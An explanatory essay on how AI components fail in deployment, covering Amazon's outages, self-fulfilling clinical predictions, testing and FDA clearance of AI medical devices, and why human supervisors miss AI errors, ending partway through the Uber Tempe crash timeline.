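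Amazon disputed much of this in a published reply, saying that only one of the incidents the meeting reviewed had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let a user's error affect more than it should have.

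The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. The briefing note covered several months, while Amazon's reply covered outages from a single week. A change can also be AI-assisted without containing AI-written code, since an engineer can ask an AI for advice and then make the change by hand. Amazon did not identify which outage followed the wiki advice, so the millions of orders lost on 5 March are not evidence of harm from AI.

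Amazon's claim that the cause was unrelated to AI is harder to accept. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business, mocked the distinction between an AI that writes bad code and one that gives bad advice. The error spread because safeguards were missing, but the AI's advice helps explain why the engineer made it. Leaving the old page in the wiki also contributed.

It is less clear that the AI tool made the outage more likely, because the engineer might have found the same page and made the same mistake without it. But a wiki page often shows when it was last edited, and an AI tool's summary may leave that out. Amazon has not published enough detail to show whether this mattered.

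The Wharton School commentary *Governing AI Agents* attributes the outage partly to language models' lack of real understanding. A more capable model might spot a contradiction between two documents, but it will have the same problem if the old page is the only one on the subject and nothing on it shows that it is out of date. The commentary also recommends making agents cite up-to-date sources, which addresses the fault more directly, though someone still has to keep the documents current.

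The Financial Times reported that Amazon would afterward require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change. Amazon also disputed this, saying it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

Several outlets then reported, citing internal documents, that Amazon had begun a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 systems that directly affect customers. According to NDTV, engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before deploying it. These rules depended on how critical the system was, not on whether an engineer had used AI, so Amazon could have introduced them without the rule it denied adopting.

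The reported reasons for the reset support Amazon's view that ordinary safeguards had failed. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, a summary of Business Insider's reporting, describes updates that spread widely because the software controlling them lacked suitable safeguards. In some cases, a rule requiring two people to authorise a change was missing or bypassed. Corrupted data sometimes took hours to correct.

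### Feedback: when a prediction changes the data

A component's output can also create a data fault. If a hospital uses a model's predictions to decide who gets treatment, the predictions affect patients' outcomes, and the hospital later uses records of those outcomes to judge the model.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give the example of a hospital that wants to offer radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, because of its side effects. The hospital decides to treat only those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it would have helped.

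Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the slow group, 90 would survive for six months with or without treatment. In the fast group, 40 would survive that long with treatment and 20 without it.

| Policy | Slow-growing: survive / die | Fast-growing: survive / die | Total deaths | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model: treat everyone | 90 / 10 | 40 / 60 | 70 | 0.77 |
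| After: treat only slow-growing tumours | 90 / 10 | 20 / 80 | 90 | 0.85 |

To work out the AUC, pair each survivor with each patient who died, and count ties as half. Before the change, there are 130 × 70 = 9,100 pairs. In 90 × 60 = 5,400 of those pairs, the survivor had a slow tumour and the other patient a fast one, so the model ranked them correctly. In another 3,300 pairs, both patients had the same kind of tumour and the same score:

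AUC before = (5,400 + ½ × 3,300) / 9,100 = 0.77

Afterwards there are 110 × 90 = 9,900 pairs, of which 7,200 are correct and 2,500 are tied:

AUC after = (7,200 + ½ × 2,500) / 9,900 = 0.85

The model's AUC has improved even though twenty more patients have died, because the model predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do badly and the hospital's decision made them do worse. Someone who monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better.

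A helpful model can instead appear to get worse. Suppose a hospital uses a model to identify 100 previously untreated people at high risk of a heart attack and gives them a preventive drug, and their heart attacks fall from 40 to 20. Another 100 people at low risk have 10 heart attacks both before and after. The model's AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.60 because the two groups' heart attack rates are now closer. If the hospital withdrew the model because its score fell, it would end a policy that had prevented 20 heart attacks.

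Checking calibration, which means comparing predicted risks with actual rates, gives more warning in the radiotherapy example. The model predicted that 40 percent of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20 percent did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be well calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changes no treatment decisions or changes them only where treatment makes no difference. A loss of calibration may therefore mean that the model has helped patients, harmed them, or been used on a different mix of patients. If engineers respond by retraining the radiotherapy model on the new records, it will predict 20 percent survival, and the calibration check will no longer show a problem.

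These mathematical results assume, for simplicity, that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful models could keep or improve their AUC, sometimes by more than 0.1, without unusually large treatment effects. They did not use patient data, so their work shows that the problem can occur under ordinary conditions but not how often it does.

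Faulty feedback can also prevent a hospital from learning that a treatment has improved. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical rule about ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Under the rule, a hospital refuses ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 percent, including some who have had a stem-cell transplant. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital's records won't show the improvement, because none of them receive the treatment.

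Acting on a prediction can hide whether it was correct, even when the outcome would have been the same. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) points out that a patient who would have died anyway may die because doctors stopped treatment based on a prediction. The death appears to confirm the prediction, but nobody has observed what would have happened with treatment.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated even though the model predicted a poor outcome. Both approaches leave less data to learn from. The patients treated despite the prediction may also differ from the rest, perhaps because a doctor noticed something hopeful that wasn't in the record. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer an experiment that randomly assigns clinicians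 to work with or without the model, then compares their patients' outcomes. They also recommend monitoring treatment decisions and patient outcomes. They read the guidance from US and European medicines regulators as focusing mostly on monitoring predictive performance, which they don't think is enough to protect patients from harmful self-fulfilling predictions.

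## How much testing is needed before an AI component can be relied on?

How much testing an AI component needs depends on how bad a failure would be and how rare it has to be. Randomly assigning clinicians to work with or without a model is the most demanding way to test it. Less demanding tests come first, and many AI components go into use based on those alone.

### The ladder of evidence

| Test | What the testers do | What they can find that the test before it could not |
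|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Score the model on records they kept back from training | Whether the model only memorised its examples |
| Another site's past data | Score it on old records from somewhere else | Whether it depends on the first site's patients, equipment or coding habits |
| Silent trial | Run it on live data and hide the output from staff | Whether today's data arrive on time, complete and in the right form |
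| Prospective study in use | Show staff the output and follow what they do with it | Ignored alarms, slower work, too much trust in the model |
| Randomised trial | Let chance decide who works with the model | Whether people fare better or worse than they would have without it |

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026), a review of AI for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, recommends much the same sequence, followed by monitoring after launch.

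*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that did well on held-out images but failed on new patients. Some infants have a swollen kidney because urine drains from it poorly. Many recover without treatment, and the model was meant to predict from an ultrasound image which infants would need surgery. Its AUC on held-out images was 0.90. Between August and December 2020, the researchers ran it silently on 523 kidneys of new patients at their Toronto children's hospital, and the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. At the threshold they had chosen, the model flagged every kidney as needing surgery.

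The new patients were younger, and more of the blocked kidneys were on the right side. The researchers gave the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney, but the AUC rose only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, since the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers converted the new images to JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85. Because they had used these patients to find the fix, they needed new ones for a fair test. They retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where it had an AUC of 0.91. It caught 97 percent of the kidneys that needed surgery but also flagged nearly half of those that didn't. A test on another hospital's archive could easily have missed the original fault if that archive also held JPEGs.

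Silent trials vary widely in quality. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) screened 891 articles and found 75 that described a silent trial. Most reported the AUC and similar scores, but far fewer checked the model's output against what was actually wrong with the patients on site. A silent trial that takes its right answers from billing codes can repeat the sepsis model's mistake on live data. There are no formal guidelines for these trials, and in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), one of the researchers says she would like silent trials to become mandatory. A buyer who hears that a product passed a silent trial should ask what the testers measured.

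Even a good silent trial cannot show how staff will respond to the AI's output, because they never see it. That takes a study in use, like the one that found Thai nurses struggling with rejected eye photographs. But without a comparison group, a study in use can't show whether the AI caused a change in outcomes. If a hospital switches on a sepsis alarm in March and deaths fall by June, the alarm may have helped, or the flu season may have ended. According to Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, tracking patient outcomes after launch can warn of a change but can't establish its cause.

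Randomisation deals with the flu season, which affects both groups alike. Researchers often randomise whole wards or hospitals, because a doctor who sees alarms for some patients may start treating the others differently too. Randomised trials of machine learning in health care are still scarce. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) cites reviews that found 41 worldwide in 2022 and 86 by 2024.

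### How many clean cases rule out a rare failure?

A randomised trial can show a clear average benefit and still be too small to catch a rare, serious failure. Suppose a component fails in a share p of cases, independently each time. The chance that n cases in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can work out the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

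n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. So after n cases without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The last column below assumes a hospital that uses the component 50 times a day.

| Claim about the failure rate | Clean cases needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 days |
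| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 months |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 20 months |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 16 years |

A component has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that just meets the target, failing on average once in 100,000 cases, has only a 5 percent chance of getting through 300,000 cases without a failure, while one that fails a tenth as often has a 74 percent chance. If a single failure occurs, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, and the testers need roughly 474,000 cases instead of 300,000.

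The same calculation applies to cars. American roads had about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven, and *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that rate. The RAND report, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence before the cars went on sale. That conclusion was about the small test fleets of 2016. A larger fleet covers the distance sooner, but then much of the evidence comes from cars already on the road.

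The upper bound of 3/n on the failure rate, after n cases without a failure, holds only for conditions like those in the test. If one patient in ten is a child, 300 cases include about 30 children, so the bound for children is 3/30, or 10 percent. If all 300 cases came from weekday mornings, they give no direct evidence about nights. The bound also assumes that checkers recognise every failure. If they miss half, it doubles to 6/n.

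An update can also void the bound, because the clean cases came from the old version. Suppose a supplier changes its model every month and the hospital has 1,500 cases a month. If the count restarts with each version, the hospital can never show a failure rate below 1 in 500. Rerunning old cases through the new version helps, but a test on past data is weaker evidence than new cases. Changes around the model matter too. In Toronto, a different file format made the model useless.

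For these reasons, 3/n is best read as an optimistic limit on what a clean record can prove. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a reliability researcher's 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, makes a similar point. It says that such calculations assume "invariance of everything", but are useful for exposing claims that would be too strong even if that were true. The post also objects to treating mileage as the only evidence, since no company would build a car without other grounds for thinking it safe. Engineers can add a clean record to what they already know from the design, simulations and independent safeguards. For example, they don't need 300,000 clean cases to show that a pump with a mechanical limit on its flow rate won't exceed that limit.

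### What US regulators require

Medical devices are a good example of how much testing AI components get in practice, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised. The list had 1,247 entries in August 2025, according to Healthcare Brew (2025), up from fewer than 700 in 2023.

Almost all of these devices reached the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* states that this does not usually require clinical data on safety and effectiveness. High-risk devices instead need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently of any other product. A third route, De Novo, is for devices of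 low to moderate risk that have no predicate.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public documents for 903 AI devices, 97.1 percent of which had come through the FDA's 510(k) pathway. The documents reported a clinical study for 505 devices, stated that there had been none for 218, and didn't say for the other 180. Of the 505 studies, 193 used past data, 41 followed patients forward without randomising them, and 12 were randomised trials. The documents gave no design for the remaining 259. So only 1.3 percent of the 903 devices had a randomised trial on the public record when the FDA authorised them, though some manufacturers may have run studies that the documents leave out.

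Equivalence is a weaker guarantee for a learned component than for, say, a new scalpel, because two models with the same purpose and the same kind of design will make different mistakes if they are trained on data from different patients. Windecker and colleagues also note that a device can serve as a predicate even after its maker has voluntarily recalled it.

The FDA defends the 510(k) route in *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*. The agency says it matches its requirements to the risk and can ask for clinical data where appropriate, and that the average submission now runs to over 1,000 pages. It also reports that fewer than 2 percent of 510(k) devices a year are subject to a recall in the two most serious recall classes, and that this share has stayed low for more than a decade.

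### Do thinly tested devices fail more often?

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database. Sixty of the devices accounted for 182 recall events, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty.

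About 43 percent of the recall events came within a year of authorisation, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general. An early recall suggests a fault present from the start, which more testing might have found. But the figure is pushed up because many of the devices were new, and a device that has been on sale for only a year can't have had a later recall.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues, 43 of which had recalls. The last column gives the model's estimates, with 95 percent credible intervals, for a typical device with no earlier safety reports.

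| Clinical study | Devices | Recalled | Estimated risk of recall within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% | 3.7% (1.2 to 12.7) |
| None | 218 | 7.8% | 4.9% (1.6 to 16.8) |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% | 5.4% (1.6 to 19.2) |

The raw recall rates differ by a factor of about three, but the estimated difference is much smaller. Ren and colleagues express it as a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly recalls occur in two groups, with 1 meaning no difference. Devices with missing study information had a ratio of 1.39 compared with devices that had a study, with a credible interval of 0.84 to 3.52. That interval includes no difference and even a slightly lower risk. Ren and colleagues still describe the risk as higher because their rule required only an 80 percent probability that the ratio was above 1.

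Part of the raw gap may come from hardware. Devices that combined software with equipment had a recall rate of 12.1 percent, against 2.1 percent for software alone, and this hazard ratio, 4.45, had an interval well above 1. A manufacturer can recall a scanner for a loose part that has nothing to do with its AI. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, so their figure of 2.8 may partly reflect hardware recalls. But Ren's method deliberately pulls weak associations towards zero, so its figure of 1.39 could be too low. The data include only 43 recalled devices, too few to determine which figure is more accurate.

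Tinglong Dai, the senior researcher on Lee's study, told MedTech Dive that the lack of required trials was "one of the most important drivers of the recalls", but neither study's evidence is strong enough to support that claim. In *PROACTIVE-AI* (2026), a model for predicting recalls relied most heavily on the number of patients in a device's clinical trials. This isn't independent confirmation, because the model was built on Lee's dataset.

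Recalls are also a rough measure of failure, because they record that a company corrected or withdrew a product, whether or not it hurt anyone. A widely used device from a company that handles complaints well will have more recalls than a little-known device that nobody checks. This may be one reason why publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices in Lee's study but had 92 percent of the recalls, though Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors to launch quickly may play a part. Companies can also fix software with an ordinary update, which the study did not count. And a model that misses one patient in five may never be recalled if no one compares its output with what happened to the patients.

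### The case against waiting

Testing can also do harm. If a tool would save one life a year in each of 100 hospitals, waiting two years for trial results would mean 200 preventable deaths. The FDA argues that when it asks for more evidence than a device's risk justifies, patients wait longer for the device and FDA staff have less time for riskier ones.

Fosset and colleagues add that a conventional trial may be out of date by the time it ends. A trial often takes several years from design to publication, and meanwhile the developers may have updated the model, or medicine may have changed. In 2016, for instance, new international guidelines redefined sepsis, so a trial running then would have had to change its outcome definition partway through. A good result at one hospital also may not carry over to the next, which weakens the case for spending years on a trial.

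These are good arguments against requiring a long randomised trial for every component, but they are much weaker against the lower steps of the ladder. Toronto's first silent trial took about five months and stopped a useless model from reaching patients. The delay also has to be weighed against the chance that the tool does harm. If the tool causes one death a year in each hospital instead of preventing one, skipping the trial leads to 200 deaths over the same two years, and the deaths may continue afterwards because nobody has the comparison that would reveal them.

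Models also don't always change too fast to be tested in a trial. Rosenthal and colleagues, who want more frequent updates, report that developers normally freeze a medical model when they deploy it and that there are few examples of later updates. Epic's first sepsis model was on the market for four years before the second version came out, long enough for a trial.

### Trials that continue during use

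The proposed answer to the problem of speed is an adaptive trial. Researchers write one master protocol, with rules fixed in advance for adding, changing or dropping treatments as results come in. Fosset and colleagues suggest treating each version of a model as a separate treatment. Patients might at first be randomly assigned to care with version 1 or care without a model. When version 2 is ready, researchers add a third group whose care uses it. At each planned check, they can drop a version that is doing worse or assign more patients to one that is doing better.

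Drug researchers have used related methods for more than 30 years, mostly in early trials where they know little about a treatment's benefits and harms. Rosenthal and colleagues want to go further with "dynamic deployment", in which a model keeps learning from its users and new patients during the trial. They treat the model, its users and the workflow as one system and judge it by results such as patient outcomes.

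Someone then has to control updates to the model. Fosset and colleagues propose that the trial's protocol specify which parts of the model may change, what checks each new version must pass, and when the hospital should go back to the old one. In their example, three months after launch, a sepsis model's predictions become unreliable for patients aged 70 and over. The hospital turns off the alerts for that group and finds that a change in workflow has altered when the data arrive. Engineers adjust the model, run it silently for seven days and then turn the alerts back on. For a more serious problem, such as a new definition of the disease, the hospital would stop using the model until a full trial had shown that it still worked.

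Seven days is enough to find a fault like Toronto's, but not a rare one. At 50 cases a day, a week without a failure would be evidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. Every new version also divides the patients into smaller groups, which makes it harder to detect differences between the versions. Checking the data five times as they accumulate raises the chance of a false positive from 5 percent to about 14 percent, unless the researchers set a stricter threshold.

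Rosenthal and colleagues would also allow dynamic deployment without a control group. This would be easier to run but would give up the main advantage of a trial, and the hospital would again have to guess at the effect of the flu season. They accept that the approach may be too risky for surgical robots and for systems that act with no human in the loop. Both papers argue for a design without testing one, so it is still unclear whether hospitals can run such trials well.

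Lee and colleagues suggest a simpler compromise in which clearances expire unless the manufacturer produces confirming evidence. Dai proposed a five-year limit. Patients would get new devices as early as they do now, but those treated in the first few years would still face the risks of incompletely tested devices.

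## Why do human supervisors miss AI errors?

When an organisation deploys an AI component with little evidence that it is reliable, it usually asks a person to catch the mistakes that testing missed. For example, a doctor reads the model's suggestion before acting on it, or a safety driver sits behind the wheel of a self-driving car. The protection this gives depends on how many errors the person catches.

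Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on automated process plants and flight decks, explains why that number may be low. She argued that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong. But the routine work kept the operator's skills fresh. An experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly, with few adjustments. After a long period of only watching, the same person may overshoot and make the output swing around its target, and then struggle to tell a fault in the plant from a clumsy correction. The operator also has to take over when the plant is behaving oddly, which requires more skill than usual.

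Operators who only watch also lose track of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

Checking the computer's decisions is no easier, because a company installs a computer to make better decisions than the operator can. Bainbridge called this checking "an impossible task". It is more feasible with many machine-learning models, because the supervisor often has information that the model lacks. For example, a nurse can see that a patient flagged for sepsis is sitting up and eating lunch.

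### The break-even catch rate

Suppose a company handles 10,000 cases a month. Its staff, working without AI, get 1 percent of the cases wrong, or 100 a month. The company replaces the staff with an AI that is faster and cheaper but gets 2 percent wrong, or 200 a month. A supervisor checks the AI's output.

Errors left = 200 × (1 − catch rate)

| Share of AI errors caught | Errors left | Compared with people alone |
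|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 80 fewer |
| 50% | 100 | The same |
| 40% | 120 | 20 more |
| 0% | 200 | 100 more |

The supervisor has to catch half of the AI's errors just to equal the old result. For other error rates, the formula is:

Break-even catch rate = 1 − (people's error rate / AI's error rate)

A supervisor who catches 40 percent of the mistakes stops 80 a month and probably looks effective, but the operation is still worse than it was before the AI.

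Supervisors can also replace right answers with wrong ones. If they do so in 0.5 percent of the 9,800 cases the AI got right, they add 49 errors, and the break-even catch rate rises from 50 to about 75 percent. But if the AI makes fewer errors than people do, the total falls even if the supervisor catches none of them, provided the AI's errors are no more serious.

### Attention when errors are rare

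If an AI has an error rate of 2 percent, its supervisor sees 49 correct answers for every wrong one. Bainbridge cites experiments from as early as 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do this monitoring. But then somebody must notice when the alarm fails, and an operator who has seen it work for a long time probably won't. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

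As an AI component improves, its errors become rarer, and supervisors may catch a smaller share of them. Missing a larger share doesn't always matter. If the error rate in the example falls to 0.5 percent, there are only 50 errors to catch, half as many as people made on their own. The danger arises when the AI is reliable enough to make its supervisor less vigilant but still worse than the people it replaced, or when its rare errors kill people.

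Too many warnings can also dull attention, as with the false sepsis alarms. In a 2026 opinion piece for the defence technology site C4ISRNET, Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, recalls the Therac-25, a 1982 radiotherapy machine that contained no AI. It often stopped with a poorly explained error message, and the operator had to press P to proceed. The messages rarely meant anything, so operators got used to restarting the machine dozens or hundreds of times a day. During a real malfunction, one operator restarted it several times and unknowingly gave repeated overdoses. The machine caused six overdose accidents, three of them fatal.

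Dickerson calls it "a design failure" to rely on a person who only signs off on what the machine proposes. That is too sweeping if it includes a pharmacist who approves orders with the patient's record at hand, because the record can give the pharmacist grounds to refuse an order. The Therac-25's operators had only an obscure message to go on when they pressed the key to proceed.

### Automation bias

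A supervisor can study a case carefully and still accept a wrong answer because a machine suggested it. This is called automation bias. People tend to follow a machine's output, or overlook a problem it failed to flag, even when there is evidence that the machine is wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade from a simulated AI, which the radiologists believed was a real new product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

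| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If these were the catch rates in the example above, all three groups would fall below the 50 percent needed to break even. The very experienced radiologists would leave 109 errors and the inexperienced ones 160. Real catch rates could be higher or lower, since no hospital would knowingly use a tool that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and people may treat a tool they have used for years differently from a new one.

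Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how the radiologists would have done without one. Another simulation, with 223 health professionals, included that comparison. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that correct advice made the professionals much more likely to decide correctly, while wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without advice.

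Doctors trained in the use of AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult suggestions from the chatbot ChatGPT. The physicians were randomly assigned to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious errors inserted by the researchers. Those assigned the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. About 30 percent of the participants never consulted ChatGPT, so the difference between the groups probably understates the effect on those who did. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial does not show whether it gave them some protection.

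The same research group then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with optional suggestions from a newer ChatGPT model. Three of the suggestions contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the suggestions. The second group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating that the researchers derived from three other language models. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

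The trial tested the general figure and the case-by-case warning together, so it can't show which helped. The warning also depends on the three other models not making the same mistake. Because half the suggestions were wrong, these physicians had far more reason to be suspicious than a doctor who sees one error in 50 cases.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a trial in real clinics, gives a more reassuring picture. It compared notes written by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't. A classifier did little better than chance at telling them apart, which the researchers call compelling evidence that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's text. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison didn't isolate the cases where the chatbot was wrong, and a doctor who copies nothing may still miss the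 same diagnosis the chatbot missed.

### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence that AI erodes medical skill comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the tool was introduced, the date determined whether it was on or off, so the researchers could see how doctors who were used to it performed without it.

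| Colonoscopies | Patients | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of 6 percentage points in unaided colonoscopies has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. However, the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

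In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London offered another explanation. The number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of that increase to a pause in Poland's screening programme, which freed the centres to take more diagnostic patients from the waiting list. The study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the number of diagnostic procedures. But the pause could also have changed which patients came.

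The last row of the table complicates the idea that AI eroded the doctors' skill. If the tool helps and the doctors had become worse only when working without it, they should have found more adenomas with AI than they used to find on their own. They found slightly fewer, though the difference was not statistically significant. A change that affected every colonoscopy in the second period, such as a different mix of patients, would explain both figures. A loss of skill that the tool only partly made up for would also explain them.

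Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call such a change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and focus on other parts. They argue that this is harmful only if the institution fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is off or wrong. A patient whose doctor is working without AI that day is affected the same way by a changed habit as by a lost skill, though a habit is probably easier to correct. The Polish researchers replied to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to give a definitive answer.

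A later trial in Norway found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. The three inexperienced doctors with the lowest rates at the start did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the group's higher final rate may not be a lasting gain. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, they found no significant change from the first phase.

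Among the experienced doctors in the Norwegian study, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the original odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure was 0.69, below that interval, so a loss as large as Poland's is unlikely in these doctors. But the lower end of the interval would still mean a drop in the detection rate from 28 to about 23 percent. The two studies also used different AI tools and counted different growths.

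Neither study tested Bainbridge's longer-term worry. The first people to supervise an automated plant learned their skills by running it by hand, but their successors won't have done so. Medicine has little evidence on this, and some of it is encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better colonoscopies later, but it included only six doctors.

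### Oversight without time, information or authority

Even an alert and skilled supervisor may not have time to intervene. Bainbridge argued that if a fault can become dangerous within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. If designers can't provide a reliable one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the plant.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, describe a hypothetical case in air traffic control. An AI recommends where in the landing queue to place an aircraft that needs to make an unplanned landing. If the recommendation keeps changing, or takes too long to understand, the controller can ignore it and lose the benefit of the AI, or accept it without understanding it. The example draws on a real incident in December 2023, when a controller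 with a heavy workload missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft whose crew had declared a fuel emergency. AI advice could help most in such an emergency, but the controller also has the least time to check it then.

Supervisors also often lack the information they need to judge the AI. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) describes a night-time sepsis alert for a patient who seems well, the third alert of the shift. The clinician has seconds to decide whether to trust it. Few clinicians have seen the validation data for the tools they use, and they seldom have a say in which tools to buy. Yet they are accountable whether they follow a recommendation or override it. The paper advises against tools that shift liability to clinicians without giving them meaningful control, unless formal evidence and governance support the tools' use.

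Supervisors may hesitate to overrule an AI even when they have the formal authority to do so. Allan Tucker of Brunel University of London, another expert the Science Media Centre consulted, suggested that a doctor might think it safer to agree with the AI, because a doctor who overrules it and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was at the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

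| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The car's sensors detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| The next four seconds | The software switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded the record of her movement with each switch |
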